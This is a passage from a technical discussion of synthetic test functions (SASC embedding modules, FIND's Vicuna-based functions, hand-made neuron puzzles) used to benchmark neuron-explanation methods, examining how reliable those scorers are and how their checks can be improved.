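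Replacing Vicuna with a stronger model might well give better judgements, but it would also change all 140 functions while keeping their names, so results on the old and new sets would not be directly comparable.

### Rules written out by hand

The neuron puzzles from OpenAI's 2023 project don't use a model to produce their scores. Each puzzle has a name, a true explanation, a list of false explanations and a set of sentences. Each sentence is a list of tokens, and the builder writes an activation next to every token on which the imaginary neuron fires. All other tokens count as 0.

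A puzzle is therefore a table of examples, not a function that can score new sentences. It suits methods that describe a neuron from its recorded activations, as OpenAI's did, because the handmade records can replace real ones. Neither SASC nor FIND's interactive agents could run on a puzzle without changes, because they need to submit new sentences. The false explanations can also be used to test a scoring procedure, which has to rate the true explanation above them.

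A scorer built from a language model's yes-or-no judgement can use rules that would be hard to implement any other way. The project page of *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives three such rules, along with GPT-4 answers that the researchers marked right or wrong.

| True explanation | Marked wrong | Marked right |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual word replaces a key word in a common idiom | "idiomatic expressions and their variations" | "replacements for typical idiomatic expressions" |
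| Years that are historically wrong, and nothing else | "numbers related to historic dates" | "incorrect historical dates" |
| Language about stopping or preventing something, but only when negated | "verbs related to cessation or stopping" | "negative sentences using the verb 'stop' in the future or present tense" |

Each of the wrong answers identifies the topic but misses the condition. A topic scorer cannot expose this kind of error, because its correct answer is just the topic. An embedding scorer could hardly implement the rule about wrong years, since a sentence that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067 should have nearly the same embedding as one with the correct date, 1066. A yes-or-no prompt could easily state the rule, but the scores would be only as accurate as the model's recall of history. In a puzzle, a person instead looks up the date once and writes down the activation.

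Puzzles take labor to make, so test sets are small. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* used only 19 puzzles, and the differences between prompts were on the edge of statistical significance.

Code, such as the character-counting module, is a middle option between a puzzle and a model. It accepts any input, takes almost no compute to run and does exactly what it specifies. It can approximate the rule about negated stopping by looking for "stop" shortly after "not" or "never". But it would miss "nothing could halt the march", and adding patterns to catch such cases eventually makes the rule too messy for any short description to be correct.

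### Images and newer judges

The same approach works for images if an object detector replaces Vicuna. In 2024, researchers following FIND's procedure built 85 synthetic image neurons using a detector that searches a picture for whatever a text describes. The activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is present. Some of these neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to a concept only under a certain condition, such as a dog only if there is also a leash. The concepts came from people's descriptions of real neurons in vision models, which are arguably a better source than the subject headings of a database. But the detector limits the set to simple things it can find in a picture.

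Language models released after 2023 now make similar judgements in interpretability research, though mostly for a different purpose. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control (2026)*, a model returns 1 for each sample that reasonably matches a description and 0 for each that doesn't. The question is almost the same as FIND's, but it is used to test the description, which an explanation method generated. The researchers use the answers to calculate how well the description separates samples that activate a feature from random ones. In FIND, the builder chose the concept, and the answers themselves are the function. The 2026 prompt also covers several samples in one call. A scorer that did this would need fewer calls, but its answer for one sample might depend on which others are in the list.

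*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models (2026)* uses a scale instead of a yes or no. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a model with nearly twice as many parameters as Vicuna-13B, sees a concept's label, a one-sentence description and the tokens most strongly linked to the part of the network that should represent the concept. It then rates the match from 1 to 5. Again the purpose is to check a component, not to build one, but a builder could borrow the scale to get more graded scores than FIND's. The score would be the average rating, weighted by the probability *p*ᵣ that the model assigns to each rating *r*:

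s = Σ r·pᵣ / Σ pᵣ

Averaging the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, is FIND's formula when the only ratings are 0 and 1. With five ratings, a word would score 4.2 if the model gave a probability of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. The 140 concepts and the words that people listed for them are public, so it would be easy to test whether "bicycle" gets a steadier score this way than from a yes-or-no question.

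## Checking that a scorer responds to its own topic

Schwettmann and colleagues collected their word lists to check that each function responds to its own concept, and Singh and colleagues ran a similar check on their modules. This check must come before testing an explanation method, because a correct description of a faulty scorer counts as a wrong answer. Suppose five of the 54 SASC modules responded to something other than their keyphrases. A method that described every module perfectly would then match only 49 keyphrases, or 91%, and the five misses would look like the method's mistakes.

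Faulty scorers can also favor the worse of two methods. If the "sports" module actually responds to any kind of competition, a method that just names the topic of a sports dataset gets credit, while one that correctly answers "competition" does not. A few such modules could reverse the ranking of two methods with similar scores.

If researchers saved effort by inspecting only the modules on which a method fails, they would excuse some of the failures without ever checking the successes, some of which may be just as undeserved.

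### The diagonal test

Singh and colleagues wrote five short phrases by hand for each keyphrase and ran every set of phrases through every module. They plotted the 2,916 average responses in a 54 × 54 grid, with one row per module and one column per set of phrases. The diagonal shows each module's average response to its own phrases, so it should be brighter than the rest of the plot if the modules work. They report that it is, and conclude that the modules reliably give high values to text on their keyphrases.

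Some cells off the diagonal should be bright even if the scorers work correctly. The two "health" modules are the same function, so each should respond about as strongly to the other's phrases as to its own. The list contains four such pairs, so eight cells off the diagonal should be about as bright as the diagonal. The cells that pair "sports" with "sports news" should be bright too.

The plot doesn't show the averages themselves. Singh and colleagues first normalized each row with softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If *m*ⱼ is a module's average response to the *j*-th set of phrases, its share is

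shareⱼ = e^(mⱼ) / Σ e^(mᵢ)

where the sum runs over all 54 sets. Some invented averages show what this does to a row.

| Average on own phrases | Average on each of the other 53 sets | Own share | Share of each other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | −0.65 | 2.25% | 1.84% |
| −1.05 | −1.25 | 2.25% | 1.84% |
| −0.63 | −0.65 | 1.89% | 1.85% |

The top two rows come out the same because softmax depends only on the differences within a row, so it removes the overall level of the scores. This matters little for SASC, which uses rankings and differences, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted to set a cutoff.

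The bottom row is more of a problem because its own phrases still have the largest share, even though its gap is a tenth the size of the others. A reader who had the shares as numbers could recover the gap by taking the logarithm of their ratio, but a heat map shows only colors, and their brightness depends on how the plotting software maps values to colors. If the scale runs from the lowest value in the plot to the highest, 54 rows like the bottom one produce just as bright a diagonal as 54 rows like the top one. A bright diagonal is therefore good evidence that each module ranks its own phrases first, but weak evidence about the size of the margin.

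Schwettmann and colleagues made the same kind of plot for their 140 concepts, with ten words per concept and the same normalization. FIND's scores lie between 0 and 1. Even a perfect function, averaging 1 on its own words and 0 on all others, would therefore have an own share of only e/(e + 139), or 1.9%, against 0.7% for each other concept.

Other ways of rescaling a row can lose even more information. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a check on labels for neurons in vision models. The check uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures for every candidate label, then rescales the neuron's average response to each label's pictures so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This is reasonable for finding which label fits a neuron best, but on the invented rows it would give the module's own phrases a 1 and everything else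 a 0 in all three cases. Printing the raw gap in units of σ_f, as SASC does for its explanation score, would be more informative.

### FIND's averages by concept

FIND's check is easier to judge because Schwettmann and colleagues also published the unnormalized averages. People listed ten words for each concept, such as "humidity" and "temperature" for climate, and the functions gave these words an average score of 0.85. Ten distractors per concept, drawn at random from the other concepts' lists, averaged 0.08.

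Those overall figures are good, and for every one of the 140 concepts the listed words score higher on average than the distractors. The team states that the scores "reliably distinguish" the two groups for all concepts, which is a generous description of some of these:

| Concept | Listed words | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| hiking | 0.384 | 0.018 |
| proteins | 0.399 | 0.072 |
| utilization and ownership | 0.402 | 0.206 |
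| ratios and proportions | 0.446 | 0.155 |
| lighthouses | 0.493 | 0.010 |
| encyclopedias | 0.642 | 0.350 |
| art | 0.991 | 0.457 |
| linguistics | 0.995 | 0.464 |
| the relationship of an element to its class | 0.893 | 0.708 |

Five concepts average below 0.5 on their own words, and 24 average below 0.7. Because most single words score close to 0 or 1, hiking's average of 0.384 probably means that Vicuna accepted about four of its ten words and rejected the other six.

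This has consequences for a method that cannot choose its own inputs. In one of FIND's settings, the method receives the scores of ten fixed words, two from the concept's list and eight distractors. If Vicuna rejects six of the ten hiking words, the chance that both of the words on display are rejected ones is

6/10 × 5/9 = 1/3

In those cases the method receives ten low scores, which aren't enough to identify the topic. It could still name hiking by luck, but we would learn nothing about its ability from a failure.

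The function for "the relationship of an element to its class" has the opposite fault. It gives high scores to most words of any kind, typically including five or six of the eight distractors. An accurate description would be something like "nearly everything", which would be marked wrong because it doesn't match the answer key.

A distractor can score high because it is on topic, even when the function works correctly. The distractors for "art" come from lists that include sculpture, poetry, theater and photography, so high scores may be right for some of them. "Natural science", with an average distractor score of 0.359, has the same problem with physics, biology and geology. The averages don't show whether the function scores unrelated words too high or the distractors are on topic, so someone would have to read the words to find out.

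Low distractor scores can mislead as well. The function for road transport averages 0.787 on its own words and 0.027 on distractors, which looks like a clean separation, yet "bicycle" and "scooter" both landed near the middle of its scale. Random distractors rarely come from so close to the boundary. Three of the other 139 lists are about transport in general, rail transport and air transport. The chance that at least one of ten random distractors comes from these three is

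1 − (136/139)¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

so there is roughly an 80% chance that this check never tried a word from the topics most likely to cause confusion. For "cemeteries and graves", the chance of drawing anything from the list for "burials graves and memorials" is only about 7%. Its low distractor score of 0.027 is therefore compatible with the two functions being almost identical.

### What a bright diagonal leaves open

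The diagonal plots are better than random distractors for finding overlapping keyphrases, because they include every pair of topics on the list. For example, the physics module scores math phrases, and the road function scores rail words. Overlaps should show up as bright cells off the diagonal, although someone still has to decide which are acceptable.

An explanation method can return any English phrase, including thousands that are not on SASC's list of keyphrases. The list has no keyphrase like "competition", so the diagonal test cannot rule out that the "sports" module responds to spelling bees and talent shows as strongly as to football. Ruling out 53 alternatives is useful, but most of them are far in meaning from the module's keyphrase, and the alternatives that would change the correct answer tend to be close to it.

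Embedding models can also miss negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested eight recent models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Instructor, the model behind the SASC modules, was not among them. A software tool negated the first sentence in each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Among the pairs people rated least similar, the models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases on average. This is unsurprising, because the negation keeps the topic and the partner often changes it. But even among the pairs people considered nearly equivalent, the negation was closer in almost a quarter of cases.

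For most topics, missing a negation does no harm, since a report on why a match did not take place is still about sports. It matters for keyphrases that express a judgment or a position, such as "good", "unbiased" or "atheistic". If "the film was not good" scores nearly as high as "the film was good", the module responds to verdicts on films in general. SASC's diagonal test comes close to checking this, because it also runs the phrases for "negative" through the "good" module. However, an embedding model could separate "terrible acting" from "great acting", which differ in an obvious word, and still miss a "not".

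SASC's check also used short phrases, but the scoring step that makes the final choice among candidate explanations uses full sentences, which the diagonal test did not cover. A sentence is more likely than a three-word phrase to mix topics, as in a report on a footballer's trial for tax fraud. FIND has less of a mismatch because its interactive agents are prompted to submit words, much like the inputs in its check.

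### A fuller check

Neither team reports testing its scorers on these harder cases. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard, although parts of it have precedents in other work.

**Compare whole distributions.** An average of five phrases conceals how much single texts vary. Suppose that on-topic and off-topic texts have average scores 0.2 apart, as in the first invented row, and that both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The area under the ROC curve, or the chance that an on-topic text outscores an off-topic one, is then

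Φ(0.2 / (s√2))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With *s* = 0.05 the area is 0.998, and with *s* = 0.2 it is 0.76. The first scorer hardly ever confuses the two groups and the second does so about one time in four, but their expected cells in the diagonal plot are identical. With *s* = 0.2, an average over only five phrases would itself be uncertain by about 0.09.

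Even a high ROC area may not be enough for a method that uses only the strongest responses. SASC, for example, summarizes phrases from a module's top 50. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 phrases, of which 100 are on topic, and a scorer's average scores for on-topic and off-topic phrases are three standard deviations apart. The scorer's ROC area is 0.983, but a threshold 3.5 standard deviations above the off-topic average leaves about 31 on-topic phrases and about 23 off-topic ones. More than 40% of the phrases given to the helper model would be off topic, because off-topic phrases are so much more common in the corpus. A builder should also report what share of a scorer's top 50 is on topic, using the same corpus as the explanation method.

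Cao's results are a reason to repeat these checks whenever the embedding model changes. For pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2, most models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1. Cao's full histograms for each model show both the shift and the overlap.

For each keyphrase, a person could write hard distractors, such as texts on neighboring topics, a broader topic or things merely associated with the keyphrase. If the keyphrase expresses a judgment, they could also write texts that negate it. For "sports", the distractors might include texts about a chess tournament, a gym's opening hours and a stadium's planning dispute. The builder has to decide in advance which of these count as on topic, which also helps clarify what the keyphrase means.

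Much of the data for this check already exists for FIND, because its diagonal plot required 196,000 scores, one from each of the 140 functions for each of the 1,400 listed words. For each function, a builder could take the ten highest-scoring words from other lists and have a person mark which ones belong to the function's concept. That would take 1,400 judgments, or a few hours of work, and would show whether the "art" function is faulty or whether the words from other lists that score high on it happen to be related to art.

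If builders adjust an instruction or reword a keyphrase until their test phrases score well, those phrases no longer provide an independent check, so builders need to hold back some sentences for testing. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) describes a safeguard for the related task of labeling neurons. A language model proposes a label after seeing texts on which the neuron fires and texts on which it does not. The model then judges whether the label applies to fresh texts of both kinds, and comparing those judgments with the neuron's activity gives precision, recall and F1, which combines the two.

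The same calculation can test a synthetic scorer, but it checks the scorer against a fixed keyphrase instead of checking a label against a fixed neuron. The builder would use half of the sentences in the keyphrase's source dataset to set a cutoff, then calculate precision and recall on the other half. If the result were poor, the builder would still need to look at the data, because the dataset's labels can be misleading, as they were for the "objective" sentences.

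A builder can drop a scorer that fails, reword its keyphrase or prompt, or correct the answer key. Dropping it is simplest. Requiring an average of at least 0.5 on listed words and at most 0.3 on distractors would remove 11 of FIND's 140 concepts, though both limits are arbitrary and stricter ones could remove more. Correcting the key keeps the test set larger. For example, the builder could change "sports" to "competition" if scores on the hard distractors suggest that the scorer responds to competition. But the builder must make the correction before seeing any method's answers, because otherwise those answers will influence the key.

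## Where the scores depart from the keyphrase

A SASC module can depart from its intended meaning in two ways. Shortening a description to a keyphrase can lose part of the meaning, as when "asks for a quantity" became "quantity". The embedding can then place the wrong texts near the keyphrase.

If the only problem is that shortening the description to a keyphrase loses some of its meaning, the module is still a sound test for the keyphrase, and it misleads only people who expect it to follow the longer description. If the embedding is at fault, the module's scores don't reliably follow the keyphrase, so the keyphrase is the wrong answer to grade explanations against. Singh and colleagues concede that this may account for some of SASC's failures, but they don't say which ones or how many.

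Judging by their descriptions, 26 of the 54 modules concern a subject, such as physics or crime. Of the other 28, ten concern a side in a dispute, eleven concern tone or form, and seven concern what a question asks for. An embedding that mostly tracks subject matter should do worst on those 28.

### Sides of a dispute

The keyphrase "Hillary" covers tweets both for and against Hillary Clinton, and its function probably rewards any text about her. The same problem is less obvious in the abortion tweets, whose keyphrases are "pro-life" for one side and "abortion" for the other. Both sides write about abortion, so the "abortion" module may score pro-life tweets as highly as the pro-choice tweets it represents.

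A keyphrase can name a side, as "atheistic" does, but that helps only if the embedding reflects it. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested this on three models, including Instructor-XL, which SASC uses. They joined an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", to a claim and ranked a collection of arguments by cosine similarity to the combined text. If the collection contained *R* arguments on the requested side, they examined the top *R* results, so a perfect model would return only those arguments. The table gives the results for Instructor-XL before and after they fine-tuned it for the task.

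| Test set | Version | Right side | Wrong side of the same claim | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out claims | original | 53.1% | 45.9% | 1.0% |
| Held-out claims | fine-tuned | 83.9% | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Arguments by GPT-5 | original | 54.1% | 32.8% | 13.0% |
| Arguments by GPT-5 | fine-tuned | 71.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% |

The held-out set had 295 supporting and 303 attacking arguments. The original model almost always found the right claim, but it did little better than chance at choosing the side. When asked for attacking arguments, it returned slightly more supporting ones (50.7%) than attacking ones (48.2%). Retrieving arguments is a different task from scoring text against a keyphrase, so these rates don't carry over directly. But a SASC module's keyphrase is usually a single word, which gives it less information than these queries gave the model, so it would be surprising if the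 module distinguished the sides better.

Fine-tuning removed most of the wrong-side results but nearly doubled the off-topic ones on the GPT-5 arguments. When Sparacino and colleagues added off-topic arguments to the training examples, Instructor-XL's off-topic share fell to 17.3%, but its wrong-side share rose again to 15.2%. With this mixed training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger and newer model, had 1.8% of its results on the wrong side and 12.4% off topic. So anyone building a stance scorer should probably start from a stronger model than SASC's and still expect to fine-tune it.

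Real data can hide the problem because people on the same side tend to use the same words. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports that participants on online deliberation platforms were more likely to approve a statement if its embedding was close to that of one of their own. The closeness might reflect a shared view, or topic, wording or style that correlates with it. Similarly, a "pro-life" module could separate the two sides just because one side uses the phrase more often.

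As a quick first check, a builder can use the "abortion" module to score the 209 tweets in favor of abortion rights and 213 pro-life tweets in the source datasets, then compute the area under the ROC curve. An area of 0.5 would mean that the scores don't distinguish the two sides, and the standard error with this many tweets would be about 0.03. To rule out vocabulary as the explanation for a higher figure, the builder also needs opposing texts in nearly the same words. Sparacino and colleagues produced such texts for training by having Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrite arguments so that they concede the facts but deny that the facts bear on the claim. The two texts in a pair shared 59% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 9% for ordinary pairs of opposing arguments.

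### Negation in short and long texts

Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes their trouble with negation to this. A sentence and its negation fit into similar contexts, so this kind of learning does little to separate their embeddings.

Some newer models do better. In one of Cao's tests, a model had to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates that mixed negations with opposites, so random guessing would score 33%. Two older models averaged 33%, and eight more recent ones averaged 59%. The best model scored 82% and was built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, but another built on a language model of that size scored only 59%.

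Cao also improved the embeddings with little computation by multiplying each coordinate by a weight that favors the coordinates most sensitive to negation. With weights learned from 200 examples, the eight models' average rose from 59% to 74%. A builder could use such weights for the keyphrases "good" and "negative" but not for "physics".

Long texts may make negation harder to detect. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a 44-word sentence about research grants produced a second version with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two versions raised the similarity to 0.98. This is a single example from the embedding model SONAR, but a similar effect is plausible for Instructor, which averages the vectors of a text's tokens. The word "not" makes up about a third of the average in a three-word phrase and about 2% in a 44-word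 sentence. These shares are only a rough guide, because "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it.

For SASC, this could mean that a "good" module responds to negation in the three-word phrases used to generate candidate explanations, but not in the full sentences used to choose between them.

### Ungrammatical text and text about grammar

"Ungrammatical" describes how someone wrote a text, whatever its subject. But the module measures how close a text is to that word, which people mostly use when discussing language. It therefore probably scores "Verbs must agree with their subjects", a grammatical sentence about grammar, higher than "Him go to store yesterday", an ungrammatical sentence about shopping. If so, SASC's answer of "language" described the function fairly and failed only because it didn't match the keyphrase.

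Other keyphrases that name a tone or form can cause the same confusion between text that has that tone or form and text about it. For example, a complaint about junk mail isn't itself spam, and an essay on sarcasm can be sincere.

The evidence is less clear on how much embeddings register syntax, if at all. Cao infers from the negation tests that embedding models prioritize topic and syntax over negation. However, a sentence and its simple negation share their syntax and nearly all their words, so the tests can't separate the effect of syntax from that of shared words.

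To test the "ungrammatical" module directly, the builder could take sentences on many subjects and break the grammar of each while changing the words as little as possible, for example by turning "the dogs bark" into "the dogs barks". The builder would then compare how much the score rises when the grammar is broken with how much it rises when the subject is changed to grammar. If changing the subject has by far the larger effect, the module responds mainly to language as a topic. The diagonal plot doesn't show which effect is larger, because it needed only phrases related to each keyphrase, and a phrase like "bad grammar" is related to "ungrammatical" but is itself grammatical.

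### Asking for a quantity and mentioning one

The keyphrases "quantity", "location", "person", "entity" and "abbreviation" stand for questions that call for an answer of that type. "Facts" and "opinion" similarly stand for requests for facts and opinions. In each case the module probably rewards text that mentions the thing, whether or not anyone is asking for it. Sets of four sentences can show whether this is true:

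| | Concerns a quantity | Concerns something else |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many moons does Jupiter have? | Who discovered Jupiter's moons? |
| Statement | Jupiter has dozens of moons. | Galileo discovered Jupiter's largest moons. |

A scorer for "asks for a quantity" should give a high score only to the question about the number of moons. A scorer for "quantity" should give high scores to both sentences in the left column. After scoring many such sets, the builder can calculate

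effect of asking = (Q₁ − Q₂) − (S₁ − S₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the average scores of the two kinds of question, S₁ and S₂ are those of the two kinds of statement, and the subscript 1 marks sentences that concern a quantity. If the result is near zero while S₁ − S₂ is large, the module responds to quantities and ignores the asking.

The builder can also look inside the embedding model, since only the explanation method needs to be limited to black-box access. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that a similarity score can mix relatedness, paraphrase, relevance and plain word overlap. They review methods that divide the score among pairs of words, one from each text. An approximate version works on any existing embedding model. For the "quantity" module, such a method could show whether a question's score comes mainly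 from "how many" or from other words.

A yes-or-no scorer is probably the better design for this type of meaning, because its prompt can be "Does this text contain a request for a number?"

### Keyphrases with no clear boundary

Some keyphrases are so broad that people would disagree about what fits them. "World" stands for world news, but the function might also give high scores to text about maps, travel or the World Cup. "Good" stands for praise of a film but probably covers approval of anything. Almost everything is an entity, so the "entity" module may give high scores to text that sounds abstract or technical, like the word itself. Even some of the modules about subjects have this problem. "Water" stands for emergencies in which people need clean water, but the keyphrase also fits swimming pools.

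"Good" can also cause a problem in SASC's scoring step, where the helper model writes phrases that are "not similar" to a candidate explanation. For "good", it might write condemnations instead of neutral text. If the module responds to verdicts of any kind, it would respond to condemnations nearly as strongly as to praise, and a correct explanation would get a low explanation score. Singh and colleagues mention this risk and suggest using neutral samples from a general corpus instead.

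FIND's scores seem to follow the keyphrase more closely when the concept is narrow. On average, words from other concepts' lists scored 0.001 on "sailing" and "cryptocurrencies" and 0.002 on "Buddhism", but 0.229 on "events and news", 0.284 on "science" and 0.302 on "computing". As with "art", some words from other lists may also belong to the broad concepts.

To find out whether the keyphrase or the scorer is at fault, a builder can have two people mark texts from across a module's whole range of scores, saying whether each one fits the keyphrase. If they agree on a share *a* of the texts, no yes-or-no scorer can match them, on average, on more than

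(1 + a) / 2

of the texts, because wherever they disagree it can match only one of them. With 70% agreement the limit is 85%. When the two people agree on little more than half of the texts, the keyphrase is too vague to serve as a known answer, however good the scorer is.

### Learned associations

A scorer built on a language model can also respond to associations that its builder never intended. Schwettmann and colleagues warn that FIND's functions may, for example, link mathematics more strongly with men than with women, though they give no measurements. Any such link is part of what the function does, so a full description would include it. But a method would get no credit for finding it, because FIND's grading tests only for exceptions that the team deliberately built in.

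FIND's scoring formula makes such associations hard to see in most inputs. Suppose an association adds 1 to *d*, Vicuna's logit for "1" minus its logit for "0". The score of a word with *d* = −7 would rise from 0.0009 to 0.0025, which most users would ignore, while the score of a word with *d* = 0 would rise from 0.50 to 0.73. A builder should therefore compare values of *d* for matched inputs, such as lists of male and female first names, and average over many pairs to limit the effect of any single name. The same comparison works on an embedding scorer's raw output. SASC's "math" module could have the same association, since Instructor was also trained on human-written text.

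### Agreement between the scorer and the helper

Instructor and GPT-3 both learned from large amounts of human writing, so they may agree on what a concept covers even where people would disagree with them. For example, both might treat "sports" as mainly team games. GPT-3 would then write test sentences about football and basketball, and the module would score them high. Neither SASC's explanation nor its score would show that the module gives low scores to angling.

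Comparing the scorer with the helper can't reveal errors that they share. Suppose each departs from people's judgment on 10% of borderline texts. If their errors are independent, they disagree with each other on 18% of those texts and make the same mistake on only 1%. But if they err on exactly the same texts, they never disagree, even though both are wrong on 10%.

Singh and colleagues found that each module tended to respond most strongly to the sentences GPT-3 had written for SASC's explanation of that module. This is good evidence that the modules and GPT-3 treat clear cases of a concept alike, but it doesn't show that people would judge borderline cases the same way. SASC performed similarly when LLaMA-2 replaced GPT-3, so its success probably isn't due to quirks of GPT-3, but two language models trained on similar text could share a bias.

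FIND has closer ties of this kind, because the model that grades descriptions is a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna-13B, which also computes the functions' scores. Schwettmann and colleagues trained the grader on descriptions written by GPT-4, one of the models whose explanations they then tested. People who did the same grading task on a sample of functions gave marks broadly similar to the grader's, which is some evidence that the grader is reliable. This comparison doesn't test the scorer's boundaries, though, because each question asked people to pick the one input that fit the function over two random distractors.

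Neither team reports asking people about borderline texts. Doing so would take fairly little work, since twenty texts for each of SASC's 50 distinct functions would require only 1,000 judgments per person.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to use only keyphrases that name a subject. In SASC's list this leaves 26 modules, or 24 after removing repeats. For a method that recovers about 90% of keyphrases, the standard error of the recovery rate would rise from about 4 percentage points with 54 modules to about 6 with 26. The test would also cover fewer kinds of meaning, and a method that can identify physics and crime may be unable to identify sarcasm or a request for a number. Anyone who wants to test those meanings would do better to score them with a yes-or-no prompt than to leave them out.

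Another remedy is to publish a reliability figure for each scorer, as FIND does, so that readers can give less weight to failures on unreliable scorers. The figure has to come from comparisons that could reveal the likely fault. For "feminism", it should measure how often supportive tweets score higher than hostile ones. A comparison with tweets about physics would give an excellent figure even if the module scored supportive and hostile tweets alike.

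Researchers could also ignore the keyphrase and grade explanations against a module's measured scores. "Language" would then beat "ungrammatical" if it predicted the scores better. This is fair to methods that correctly describe a faulty module, but it gives up the known answer that made synthetic modules attractive. Researchers would also have to choose inputs and a measure of fit, which is what makes real neurons hard to grade. Choosing inputs is easier here, because it is practical to score a whole corpus with an embedding module.

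A compromise is to keep the keyphrases and test each one as an explanation. The builder would compute SASC's explanation score for the keyphrase "ungrammatical" and for the phrase the method returned, using the same module and corpus. If the returned phrase scores clearly higher, the builder should report that module separately instead of counting it as a failure of the method. People should write the test sentences, because sentences from the helper model would bring its shared biases into the check.

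## Testing explanation methods on the scorers

SASC searches a large stock of ready-made phrases for a scorer's keyphrase. In FIND, a language model agent tries a few words of its own choosing, reads the scores and decides what to try next. Neither team ran the other's method on its scorers, so their success rates can't be compared directly. But both sets of results suggest that methods fail mainly because they don't try enough text on the scorer's topic.

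### SASC on a single module

To explain the "sports" module, SASC first cuts a corpus into trigrams, or runs of three consecutive words. For example, "The striker scored twice on Sunday" gives four trigrams, from "the striker scored" to "twice on Sunday". SASC then removes duplicates, scores each remaining trigram with the module and ranks them by score.

It then picks 30 of the top 50 phrases at random and asks the helper model, GPT-3, what theme they have in common. The random choice keeps the summary from relying too much on the few highest-scoring phrases. GPT-3 writes five candidate explanations.

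To choose among them, SASC asks GPT-3 for ten texts similar to each candidate and ten that are not similar. Singh and colleagues describe these texts as sentences, although their prompt asks for "phrases". SASC runs all of them through the module and calculates

explanation score = E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)] / σ_f

where E stands for the average, Text⁺ for the related texts and Text⁻ for the unrelated ones. Here is how three candidates might compare, using invented responses and a σ_f of 0.05:

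| Candidate | Average on related texts | Average on unrelated texts | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| physical activity | −0.66 | −0.75 | 1.8 |
| team games | −0.62 | −0.75 | 2.6 |
| sports | −0.58 | −0.74 | 3.2 |

SASC would return "sports" with its score of 3.2. This step takes little computation because the module processes only 100 texts for five candidates. Most of the module's computation goes into the trigram search, which grows in proportion to the number of unique trigrams. Singh and colleagues list 9.2 million unique trigrams for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

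Ten texts of each kind is a small sample, though. If the responses to single texts vary with a standard deviation of 1σ_f, the explanation score has a standard error of

√(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45

and the difference between two candidates' scores has a standard error of about 0.63. So even if the averages in the table were exactly right in the long run, a fresh batch of texts would put "team games" ahead of "sports" about one time in six.

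Keeping the best of five also inflates the score that SASC reports. Five equally good candidates would get different scores by chance, and the highest would be about 0.5σ_f too high on average. To get an unbiased score, a user can have the helper model write 20 new texts for the winning candidate and score it again using those texts.

An embedding module may also make the summarizing step easier than it looks. If the corpus contains the word "sports", phrases with that word in them probably lie closest to the keyphrase. The 30 phrases may then repeat the answer, and GPT-3 may only need to pick out the repeated word. People rarely write "ungrammatical" or "derogatory" in a tweet or a question, so the phrases for those modules probably contain the keyphrase less often, and SASC missed both. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to do by removing every trigram that contains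 the keyphrase and running SASC again.

### Results in three settings

Singh and colleagues ran SASC on all 54 modules in three settings, with three random seeds each, and judged by hand whether each explanation matched the keyphrase. Their main baseline summarizes the top phrases but doesn't use explanation scores to choose among the candidates.

| Setting | SASC | Baseline without the scoring step |
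|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.883 | 0.753 |
| Restricted corpus | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| Noisy module | 0.679 | 0.456 |

The scoring step reduces the baseline's failures in every setting, by about half in the default setting, a little over a quarter with a restricted corpus and about 40% with a noisy module.

SASC's standard errors are 0.03 in the default setting and 0.04 in the other two, about what 162 independent runs would give. But the three runs on each module are not independent, since a module that is hard to explain will probably be hard with every seed. If the seed made no difference, the standard errors would be about 0.04 and 0.06. The gap between 0.667 and 0.679 could therefore easily be chance, but the drop from 0.883 to either is too large to be.

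The default figure of 0.883 overstates how well SASC performs, because the trigrams come from the module's own dataset and may reveal the topic. The dataset can also lead to wrong answers. For the keyphrase "subjective", SASC returned "art and expression". That module's dataset consists of snippets from film reviews, so the explanation may describe the reviews better than it describes the function.

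In other answers in this setting, SASC adds detail to the keyphrase. For "atheistic" it returned "atheism and related topics, such as theism, religious beliefs, and atheists", which Singh and colleagues counted as correct. The explanation covers belief as well as disbelief, which may well be accurate for an embedding module, since it probably gives high scores to both.

#### A corpus from another module

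In the restricted setting, the trigrams come from one of the 54 datasets, chosen at random. The "physics" module might therefore be tested on trigrams from tweets about abortion. SASC can still get some information from them, because it only needs the phrases closest to physics, and even an unsuitable corpus may contain a few related to physics.

The random dataset is sometimes on topic by chance. Eleven of the 54 datasets concern emergencies, so each emergency module has about a one-in-five chance of getting one of them. For "physics", the chance of getting research abstracts in physics, math, statistics or computer science is about 7%.

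In most cases, though, GPT-3 can't guess the keyphrase from the corpus's general subject and has to rely on which phrases the module ranked highest. So 0.667 is better evidence than 0.883 that SASC learns from the module's responses. It is probably lower than SASC would score in practice, since a researcher with an unknown module would use a broad corpus, not a narrow one on the wrong subject.

#### Noise in the summarizing step

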